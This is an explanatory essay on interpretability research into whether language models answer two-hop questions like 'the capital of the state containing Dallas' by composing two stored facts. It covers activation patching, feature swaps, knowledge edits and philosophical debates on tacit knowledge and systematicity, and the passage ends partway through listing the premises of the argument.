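# Whether clean counterfactual edits show that a language model reasons compositionally

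## Two-hop questions and edits to a model's internal state

A two-hop question is one whose answer depends on two facts in sequence. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is Austin, because Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. Large language models answer many such questions correctly without writing down the intermediate step, and the answer alone doesn't show how they reached it. A model might retrieve the first fact and use it to find the second. Or it might go straight to the answer because its training text mentioned Dallas, capitals and Austin together so often.

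Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, try to tell these possibilities apart by changing a model's internal state while it processes a question. If they change the state to represent California instead of Texas, and the model then outputs "Sacramento", the model seems to have used the intermediate fact. How much this proves depends on exactly what the researchers changed and measured.

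### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and position in the text is called a hidden state.

A layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the text so far, forms a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result to the hidden state. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Many researchers think of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern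 and the second writes out what the model has learned to associate with it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that attention mostly routes information and MLPs often retrieve facts.

Both parts add to the hidden state and don't replace it. Leaving out some rescaling, the state at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

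The running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds to it stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, so an edit at one layer carries forward through the layers above. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, $W_U$, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

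On the Dallas question, a two-step computation might begin with an MLP at the position of "Dallas" adding information about Texas to the hidden state there. Attention would then carry that information to the end of the question. Once "Texas" and "capital" were both present in the same hidden state, a later MLP would add "Austin". Barez and colleagues warn that transformers often hold the same information in many places, so the real computation is unlikely to be this tidy.

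### Written and latent reasoning

A two-hop question has the form $y = g(f(x))$, where $x$ is the head entity (Dallas), $f$ is the first relation ("the state containing"), and $z = f(x)$ is the bridge entity (Texas). The second relation is $g$ ("the capital of"), and $y = g(z)$ is the answer (Austin). This notation describes only the question, so the claim that a network computes $f$ and then $g$ needs separate evidence.

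When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", it puts the bridge entity, Texas, into the text and can use it as input before producing the answer. In latent reasoning, the model writes no such step, so everything has to happen in one pass through the layers. If the model works in sequence, it must find Texas early enough for a later layer to retrieve the capital.

Until recently, models were poor at answering two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) described the earlier evidence as mixed and inconclusive. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3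 Pro got 46%, and 60% when filler tokens followed the question. So at least the stronger models now have a latent ability that needs explaining.

### Reading a hidden state

A hidden state is hard to interpret directly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. The simplest tool for interpreting it is the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as though the model had stopped there. This produces a ranked list of tokens. On a two-hop question, the bridge entity sometimes appears near the top of this list, even though it is in neither the question nor the answer.

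The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last one, which is often false. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. They measured how small changes to a hidden state at a given layer affect the final layer, averaged this over a thousand prompts, and used the average to translate the hidden state before applying $W_U$. They report readable content in layers where the logit lens gives noise. The method is new, and at least one outside attempt to reproduce it on a small, older model was unsuccessful (*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*).

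Feature dictionaries take a different approach. A feature, in this literature, is usually a direction in the space of hidden states that goes with some concept, such as Texas. To find features, researchers train a second network to rebuild the first network's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a very large stock:

$$h \approx Dz, \quad \text{with most entries of } z \text{ equal to zero.}$$

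Here $z$ is a list of feature strengths, not the bridge entity. The columns of $D$ are the features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a variant that has 30 million features. Such replacements are rough approximations. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest dictionary for that model, and the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers correct for these errors when they study a particular prompt, but the corrected replacement may still reach the same output by a different mechanism,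 so they treat their findings as hypotheses and test them by perturbing the original model.

Even a perfect reading of a model's internal state would leave the main question open, because a model can hold information that it never uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that this is a practical concern. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a given language, such as Spanish, and set four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language. The Jacobian lens showed the name of the language at similar rates in all four. The researchers then overwrote "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states. The model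 now named French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected the foreign sentence. The model plainly used some information about the passage's language for those two tasks, but did not get it from the representation that the lens had identified.

### Ways of intervening

Only an intervention, then, can show that a model uses what a lens or a dictionary finds. The basic measurement is the same in most cases. Researchers choose a number $M$ that summarises the output, such as the probability of "Austin", and compare it with and without the edit:

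$$\text{effect} = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{edited run}).$$

In **ablation**, researchers set part of the hidden state to zero or to its average value, or delete its component along one direction, and measure how far performance falls. A large fall means the model needed that part for the task. It doesn't show what the part contributed, since breaking almost anything important will lower the probability of "Austin". If performance doesn't fall, the result is also ambiguous, because a second route through the network may have done the same work.

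**Patching** puts something specific in place of what it removes. It takes two runs. The researchers first give the model a donor question, say about the state containing Oakland, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. They then give it the recipient question about Dallas, overwrite the hidden state at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The technique has several names, and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as the same thing. One common score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

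$$\frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{recipient})}{M(\text{donor}) - M(\text{recipient})}.$$

A value near 1 means that the patch reproduced the donor's behaviour, and a value near 0 means that it did almost nothing.

Researchers use patches for different purposes. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), the donor is the same question with random noise added to its subject. Each patch damages one hidden state, which makes it closer to an ablation, and the researchers record how much the probability of the right answer drops. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the researchers replaced the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different single-fact question. This patch should not change the answer, and they checked whether it did. If the answer stays the same, the later layers can use the entity regardless of which fact led to it.

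Patching a whole hidden state changes much more than the bridge entity. **Adding or swapping features** is narrower. To add a feature, researchers take its direction $v$ and replace the hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To swap two features, they measure how much of each is in the hidden state and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The Texas-to-California edit by Lindsey and colleagues is also of this kind. They turned down Texas features from their dictionary and turned up California ones.

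**Knowledge edits** change the model's weights, the matrices it learned in training. A well-known method, ROME, finds the MLP layer that matters most for recalling a given fact, then makes a small change to that layer's second matrix so that the same pattern brings up a different association. Unlike the other interventions, which last for a single run on a single input, a knowledge edit stays in the model and affects every later question. Researchers check whether the model now gives the new fact and whether its other knowledge has survived. Barez and colleagues note that ROME and other early methods did substantial damage to general abilities, and that newer ones do much less. Two-hop questions provide a further test. If an edit moves Dallas to California in the model's stored facts, a model that works in two steps should start giving Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas,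 although nobody edited that answer.

### When an edit is clean

Some edits give much more convincing results than others. A clean edit meets three conditions.

The output has to change to the exact answer the hypothesis predicts, not just away from "Austin". *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), which studies models that look up chains of made-up facts and write out each step, usefully scores each patch as a success if the model gives the answer that the inserted fact implies, a disruption if it gives some other new answer, and no change if it keeps the old one. On the Dallas question, "Sacramento" would be a success and "Houston" a disruption. A disruption shows only that the edited place matters, which an ablation would also show.

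An edit also has to leave unrelated outputs unchanged. One that made the model answer "Sacramento" to everything would pass the first test but provide no evidence about Texas. To guard against this, the study of stated steps includes control patches at random positions and from unrelated items whose entities appear nowhere in the current facts. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides the size of an edit's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others.

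Finally, the result has to hold across many cases. Published examples are often the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues are open about this: their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. Larger tests give a better idea of reliability. On 50 two-hop prompts, with replacement entities picked at random from the same category, the swaps by Gurnee and colleagues brought the predicted answer to the top in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. (Researchers who compare networks with simple algorithms report a similar figure for patches, the interchange intervention accuracy.)

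There is no agreed success rate above which an edit counts as reliable, so cleanness is a matter of degree. Failed swaps are also hard to interpret, because the model may not have been using the bridge entity on that question, or the researchers' direction for "spider" may not closely match the one the model uses.

Suppose that after the edit from Texas to California, the model outputs "Sacramento", its other answers stay the same, and the same kind of edit works for nearly every city and state the researchers try. A model that finds the state and then retrieves its capital would behave like this. Do these results show that the model combined two facts, or could a model that only looks up stored answers pass the same test?

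## What counts as composing two facts and what counts as looking up an answer

A model that combines two facts is also looking things up. To answer the Dallas question in two steps, it has to look up Dallas's state and then that state's capital, using facts stored in its weights during training. The useful question is therefore whether the weights store a whole answer for each question or parts that many questions share, rather than whether the model is reasoning or looking things up.

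The difference is easy to count in a small example. Suppose a model has to handle 50 cities, five in each of 10 states, and three facts about each state: its capital, its official bird and the year it joined the Union. That makes 50 × 3 = 150 two-hop questions. The model could store 150 whole answers. Or it could store 50 entries that give each city's state and 10 × 3 = 30 entries that give the facts about states, which is 80 in all. With $n$ cities, $m$ states and $k$ facts per state, the totals are

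$$\text{whole answers: } nk \qquad\qquad \text{reusable parts: } n + mk.$$

A fourth fact about every state would add 50 entries to the table of whole answers but only 10 to the store of parts. With only one fact per state, though, the store of parts would be larger, at 60 entries compared with 50. If the model can already name each city's state and answer direct questions about states, it has the 80 entries anyway, and a table of whole answers would be extra. But training doesn't guarantee the smallest store, and a large network has room for both the table and the parts.

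### Five computations behind a right answer

At least five different computations could lie behind correct answers to these questions.

In **direct lookup**, the model gets from the head entity and the question to the answer without computing the bridge entity. For example, it could link "Dallas" and "capital of its state" to "Austin" without computing "Texas". The network doesn't have to store these links as a list, because a single matrix that mapped each city's vector close to its answer's vector would have the same effect. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, call processing direct when they detect no sign of the intermediate value, such as a bridge entity. This is a weaker condition, because the bridge entity could be present in a form their tools can't detect.

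**Relay** describes what happens at one site in the network, not how the model stores facts. Earlier layers have already produced "Austin", by whatever method, and the site only passes it on. An edit there can change the output without changing the computation that found the answer.

A model with a **restricted table** does compute Texas from Dallas. It then looks Texas up in a table that it uses only for two-hop questions, and that covers only the pairs of bridge entity and relation that appeared in those questions during training. If the training text contained two-hop questions about eight of the ten states, the table has 24 entries. If Nevada is one of the other two states, the model may correctly answer that Reno is in Nevada and that the capital of Nevada is Carson City, but still fail when asked for the capital of the state containing Reno.

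Transformers have a structural reason to store some facts twice, because their layers run in a fixed order. If the fact about Nevada's capital is stored in layer 10 and the model only works out "Nevada" in layer 15, it can't use that copy and needs another in a later layer. Training directly favors building the second copy only for facts that the training text uses as second hops.

With **shared facts**, the model looks up the bridge entity in the same 30 entries it uses to answer one-hop questions such as "What is the capital of Texas?" Once the model can place a city in a state, it can answer any question about that city's state that it could answer if the state were named. This is probably what most people mean when they say that a model reasons in two steps.

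The last possibility, **separate cues**, involves no stored fact about the capital of Texas at all. "Texas" adds support to everything Texan and "capital" adds support to every capital:

$$\text{score}(y) = a(z, y) + b(g, y),$$

where $a$ is the support that the bridge entity $z$ gives to a candidate answer $y$, and $b$ is the support from the relation $g$. Say each cue is worth 2 points. Texas gives 2 to Austin, Houston, the mockingbird and 1845, and "capital" gives 2 to Austin, Sacramento, Carson City and the rest. Austin gets 4 and nothing else gets more than 2. Austin wins because it is the only candidate that is both Texan and a capital.

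Separate cues can't handle every set of facts. Suppose the bridge entities are two people, Ann and Bea. Ann's teacher is Tom and her doctor is Sam, while Bea's teacher is Sam and her doctor is Tom. Let $d$ be Tom's score minus Sam's. Because the scores are sums, $d$ is a sum too, with one term for the person and one for the relation, and so

$$d(\text{Ann, teacher}) + d(\text{Bea, doctor}) = d(\text{Ann, doctor}) + d(\text{Bea, teacher}).$$

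Correct answers would make both terms on the left positive and both terms on the right negative, which is impossible. A model that gets all four questions right must have something that responds to the person and the relation together, such as an MLP pattern that needs both. Questions about state capitals never have this crossed structure, because no city is the capital of two states, so correct answers to them can't rule out separate cues.

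### What happens when one entry changes

The five computations can agree on every answer and still come apart when someone changes a single stored entry.

| Computation | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | The entry for Dallas and "capital" now gives Sacramento | One two-hop answer changes. Dallas keeps the Texan bird and year, and the other Texan cities keep Austin. |
| Relay | An entry used by the earlier layers | The relayed answer follows whatever the earlier layers now produce. The relay has no entries of its own. |
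| Restricted table | The two-hop entry for Texas and "capital" now gives Houston | The capital question changes for all five Texan cities. "What is the capital of Texas?" still gets Austin. |
| Shared facts | The only entry for Texas and "capital" now gives Houston | The same five answers change, and so does the answer to the direct question. |
| Separate cues | "Capital" no longer supports Austin | Austin loses its lead on every question about the capital of Texas, and no new answer takes its place. |

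Changing the first hop gives a different pattern. If the entry for Dallas's state now gives California, all three Dallas answers change in a model with shared facts. They also change in a model with a restricted table if the table covers California. In a model that uses direct lookup, only the answer to which state Dallas is in changes.

Real networks won't match the table exactly, because the same weights help store many facts and changing one entry usually disturbs others. Of the usual interventions, only a knowledge edit changes an entry, while a patch changes what the later layers look up.

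### Knowing a language as a list or through its parts

Philosophers of language faced the same choice about human speakers in the 1980s. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence, such as "'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald." A rival theory has 21 axioms: ten for what the names refer to, ten for what the predicates mean, and one for how to combine a name with a predicate. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence. Evans asked what could make it true that a speaker who has never formulated either theory tacitly knows one and not the other.

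His answer was about causes. Someone who knows the language through its parts has twenty internal states, one per word. Two of them help explain the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each helps explain the reactions to ten sentences. Someone who knows the language as a list has 100 separate states, one per sentence.

Evans thought that learning would provide evidence. Suppose a speaker understands every sentence built from five of the names and five of the predicates, and then learns what two sentences with a new name, *f*, mean. The 21-axiom theory predicts that the speaker can now understand *f* with the other three predicates, without ever having heard those sentences. On the list theory, those three sentences are unrelated to the two that the speaker learned. Loss of language would provide similar evidence. If a brain injury leaves a speaker unable to understand one sentence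 containing a name, and the speaker also stops understanding every other sentence with that name, the speaker's grasp of them probably had a common basis. Evans granted that such evidence would make the list theory very implausible without strictly refuting it. A causal account of what happens in the speaker's brain would settle the matter.

Researchers who study neural networks are much closer to having such an account. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only computing resources limit what these researchers can observe and change inside a network. Evans's learning test also applies to neural networks. A researcher can teach a model that a newly founded town is in Texas, then ask for the capital, bird and year of the town's state. A model that uses shared facts can answer all three questions, while one that looks up each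 answer directly would need three more entries. A model with a restricted table would also pass this test. To distinguish it from a model that uses shared facts, the researcher has to put the new town in a state that has never appeared in the model's two-hop questions, such as Nevada.

Loss is weaker evidence than Evans suggested. Martin Davies showed this in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987) with an example that the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient keep the cells alive, and a failure of supply destroys memories in the same pattern that losing a word would produce. An observer would conclude that the speaker understood the sentences through their parts, even though the speaker had only memorized a list. Davies explained that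 the supply system isn't sensitive to the information in the cells.

Davies therefore proposed a stricter test based on how the speaker makes revisions. If *a* turns out to name Harry and not John, a speaker who relies on parts makes one correction, which changes the meanings of the ten sentences that contain *a*, while the speaker with the grid has to rewrite ten cells.

The same distinction applies to experiments on language models. An ablation is a test by loss, so even if it makes every question about Texan cities fail, the deleted part could, like the nutrient supply, be necessary for the answers without carrying the information that the state is Texas. Replacing Texas with California and getting California's capital, bird and year is closer to revision, and it is much harder to explain if the edited part carries no information about the state.

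According to the blog post, revision may not be safe either, because there could be a nutrient story for it too. For example, a grid could have a mechanism that rewrites the other nine cells in a row whenever one changes. But the mechanism would have to turn "John is happy" into "Harry is happy" in one cell and "John is bald" into "Harry is bald" in another. To do that, it would have to handle names and predicates separately, so the speaker would still have the parts, in the mechanism if not in the grid.

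Crispin Wright (1986) raised a different objection in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* Suppose the evidence shows that a single brain state underlies a speaker's grasp of all ten sentences containing *a*. One could account for this evidence by adding that claim about the brain to the list of 100 meanings, without also claiming that the state has the content "*a* stands for John". Wright also noticed that Evans had 21 axioms but only 20 states, because the axiom for combining names with predicates has no state of its own.

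*Tacit Knowledge* (1997), a handbook chapter on the dispute, defends Davies's "mirror constraint", which roughly requires the structure of a theory of meaning to match the causal structure of the speaker's ability. For two-hop questions, researchers can leave much of the disagreement unresolved. The five computations differ in what depends on what, and researchers can test that without settling the hard question of whether a hidden state really *means* Texas. The missing state isn't a problem here either, because in a transformer the rule for combining facts may just be the arrangement that carries the result of one lookup to the layers that perform the next.

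Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies a later version of Davies's account to language models. This version mainly requires that inputs with related meanings go through a common component. Budding's example is a toy network that names the city where a sight is located. If a single component handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, changing it changes the answer to all of them, whereas if the network has memorised each sentence separately, a change affects only one.

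Davies argued that networks with distributed representations couldn't meet his own standard. The pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern could always trigger the same component. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough, and that language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors. She cites the original ROME experiments as preliminary evidence that some models meet this relaxed standard. In those experiments, an edit to one fact mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged.

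That is reasonable evidence that a model doesn't store every sentence separately. But it concerns different wordings of one fact, and two-hop questions require combining two facts. A model with a restricted table could have one component for "the capital of Texas" in all its one-hop wordings and another for all its two-hop wordings. Each component would pass Budding's test, but the model still couldn't use a one-hop fact as a second hop.

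### Systematicity and the giant table

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a more ambitious argument from the way mental abilities are connected. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity and explained it by saying that thoughts have parts which the mind can rearrange. They thought connectionist models, the networks of simple units from which today's language models descend, offered no such explanation unless the network happened to implement a system of symbols with the right structure.

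On two-hop questions, systematicity would mean that a model that can name the capital of the state containing Dallas can do the same for Reno, if it knows Reno's state and Nevada's capital. Shared facts would explain why these abilities occur together. A full table of 150 answers to whole questions would produce the same pattern, but only because someone had filled in every entry. Removing the entry for Reno and "capital" would leave the other 149 answers unchanged.

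Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case of a complete table, a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because people did all the thinking when they chose the entries. If Block is right, whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, so good conversation alone cannot show that it is intelligent.

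Table size alone gives no reason to think that a language model isn't using direct lookup on a particular two-hop question. For questions about the capitals of American states, a table of 150 answers is tiny by the standards of a network with billions of weights, and so is a table of 150,000. The usual objection to a machine that converses by lookup is that nobody could ever build it. With ten sensible remarks to choose from at each of 80 turns, there would be $10^{80}$ conversations, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. That objection holds for conversation and for any other test with enough possible combinations, but state capitals have too few.

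### Composition in a case and systematic composition

"The model composes two facts" can mean two things, and one is much easier to satisfy than the other.

**Composition in a case** means that the model answers a particular question by computing the bridge entity and using it to obtain the answer. A model might do this for Dallas but rely on direct lookup for New York City, which appears far more often in its training data. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both kinds of processing in a small Llama model. **Systematic composition** means that the model uses the same stored second-hop facts for every bridge entity, including in combinations that were absent from its training data.

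A model that uses shared facts is composing, and is systematic if those facts serve every bridge entity, while a model that looks up the answer directly is doing neither. A model with a restricted table composes in each case its table covers, but it isn't systematic, which a researcher couldn't discover by testing only familiar questions. Finding a relay doesn't show whether a model composes or is systematic, because both depend on what the earlier layers did.

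Separate cues are hard to classify. If the model got "Texas" from "Dallas", it computed and used the bridge entity, so it meets the definition of composition in a case. It can also handle some new combinations. As long as "Nevada" and "capital" both support Carson City, it will answer correctly for Reno even if it has never encountered the two cues together. But it has no second fact to retrieve, and it would fail on Ann and Bea. Whether to call this combining two facts is partly a matter of taste, and it is more useful to know where the model fails.

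One objection to requiring systematic composition is that people don't meet that standard either. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that critics of symbolic theories of mind have long pointed out that human thinking often departs from ideal compositional and logical behaviour. People can know two facts and fail to put them together. They also learn a lot by rote, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. If one failure on Reno were enough to show that a model doesn't compose, similar failures would show that most people don't either.

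The objection shows that we shouldn't require a model to be fully systematic before we say it composes facts. It seems fairer to ask how far its composition extends and to treat this as a matter of degree. Budding takes this view of the editing results, in which edits didn't always carry over to paraphrases and sometimes changed other facts.

But the pattern of failures still matters. Someone who misses the capital of the state containing Reno has usually had a lapse, and will get it right after a hint or on another day. They are about as likely to slip on a familiar state as on an unfamiliar one, as long as they know the facts equally well. A restricted table fails on Nevada every time, for every city in the state, however well the model knows Nevada's capital. Nevada differs from Texas only in which two-hop questions were in the training text. Such failures show that the model can't use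 its knowledge of Nevada as a second hop, and the fact that people have lapses doesn't excuse them.

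## The argument from a clean edit to composition

The Texas-to-California swap comes from an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" with 98% probability. They wanted to know whether the model had first worked out "Texas" or had memorised the ending of a similar sentence.

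### From Dallas to Austin

They began by drawing an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others on this one prompt. To build it, they used the replacement model, corrected to match the original's output on this prompt, and held the attention weights fixed. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, and the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

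$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The researchers dropped the weak connections and sorted the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles.

Six groups of features matter here. Three respond to words in the prompt: "Dallas", "state" and "capital". A fourth, "Texas", contains features for various Texan topics, none specific to Dallas or Austin. Of the other two, "say a capital" pushes the model towards outputting capitals in general, and "say Austin" pushes it towards "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from "state", while the capital features activate "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly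 to "say Austin", bypassing Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time, setting each to −2 times its normal activity, which goes further than deleting it. Inhibiting the Dallas features lowered the activity of Texas and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model's most likely outputs became other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the capital features lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on Texas. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. The Dallas branch therefore seems to supply the place, and the capital branch the kind of answer.

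Some of the agreement between the graph and these tests is trivial. Lindsey and colleagues apply an edit over a range of layers and let the model run freely only after the last one. Inside the range, features can change only through the direct effects that the graph already contains, so those changes must match its predictions. After the range, the results could have contradicted the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

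The swap was a test of that kind. They traced a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and found a parallel graph with California in the place of Texas. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, set the Texas features to −2 times their normal activity, and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places:

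| City in the second prompt | Inserted place | Strength of the insertion | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

Features for the three places that aren't US states had to be inserted much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had set up. This may be partly because the prompt still referred to a "state".

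*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) concludes that, on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model performs genuine two-step reasoning, which "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". The paper's case studies show only that such mechanisms occur in particular examples. These examples come from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked, and the paper calls them a biased sample. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is less careful. It concludes that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", although the paper found signs of both.

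We can't tell from the swap how much the shortcut contributes. The Dallas features stayed active throughout, so their direct connection to "say Austin" was presumably still promoting Austin, yet the model gave a different answer. That might mean the shortcut is weak. But setting features that normally promote Austin to −2 times their usual value makes them suppress it, which could have cancelled out even a strong shortcut.

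### Earlier interventions on two-hop questions

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues studied many more questions with a gentler intervention. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested three sizes of Meta's open model LLaMA-2 and looked for each hop separately.

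For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured how strongly the hidden state pointed to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". At the best layer, this score was higher than when the prompt named another song, such as "Thriller", for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

For the second hop, they asked whether a stronger internal "Stevie Wonder" would make the model treat the question more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let $R(h)$ be the recall score just described and $C$ a measure of how similar the model's output probabilities are for the two prompts. They moved the hidden state $h$ in the direction that raises $R$ fastest,

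$$h(\alpha) = h + \alpha \nabla_h R(h),$$

and checked whether $C$ began to rise, that is, whether $dC/d\alpha$ was positive at $\alpha = 0$. At the best layer it was positive for 61% to 65% of prompts, again against 50% by chance, and larger models did no better than small ones. Yang and colleagues describe the evidence as substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. This is close to the rate expected if the two successes were independent, since 0.71 × 0.64 is about 0.45, so it does not by itself show a connected two-step route. The comparison is rough because the two rates can peak at different layers. Results also varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts, while others showed almost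 no sign of two-step reasoning.

A positive slope shows that a small push towards Stevie Wonder helps, but not how much the model relies on him. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the pathway they measured may not be the main one that determines the answer. But they looked at one layer and one position at a time, so they may have missed reasoning spread more widely across the network.

Later that year, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) studied where in the network each hop happens and why models that know both facts often fail to combine them. They built a set of 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each of six open models, they removed questions the model could still answer without the song or without the words "the performer of", since a correct answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" suggests a direct association between the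 song and Yoko Ono.

One study read hidden states by inserting each one into a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and letting the model continue. If the model described John Lennon, the state counted as encoding him. On questions the models answered correctly, the study found the bridge entity, such as Lennon, at the end of a phrase like "the performer of Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the answer at the end of the whole prompt in 71% to 86%. In a 40-layer LLaMA 2 model, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the answer around layer 17.

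Two-step reasoning predicts that order. But if the model carries "John Lennon" to the end of the prompt and looks up his spouse there, his name should be readable at that position before the answer is. In three of the six models, it became readable there later, on average, than "Yoko Ono" did. The averages cover different sets of questions, so this doesn't refute the two-step account, but it leaves unclear how the result of the first hop reaches the second.

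Biran and colleagues then studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately. They suspected that the model had identified Lennon too late, after the layers that store the fact about his spouse, as in the earlier example of Nevada's capital. They tested this with a method called back-patching. They ran the question once and saved the hidden state at a later layer, then ran it again and inserted the saved state at an earlier layer, in the same token position. The layers in between could now use information that hadn't been available to them the first time.

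Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these failures, depending on the model and the position. These rates overstate how well the method works, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. Nobody knows in advance which pair to use, so Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to improve a model. But the inserted state came from the same question and added no outside facts, so the repairs suggest that the missing knowledge was often already in the network, in layers that the computation had passed too early to use it.

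Neither of these studies replaced the bridge entity with a different one and checked for the answer that the new entity implies, so the swap from Texas to California is more striking.

### Five premises

According to Anthropic, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" shows that the model is "using the intermediate step to determine its answer". Getting from there to the claim that a model composes facts in general takes at least five premises:

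1. The edited state holds the bridge entity and not the answer.
2. Later layers use it as that entity.
3. The edit leaves the model in a state it could normally reach.
4. Unedited runs use the same route.
5. The tested cases represent untested ones.

The first four would establish composition in a case. Systematic composition needs the fifth as well.

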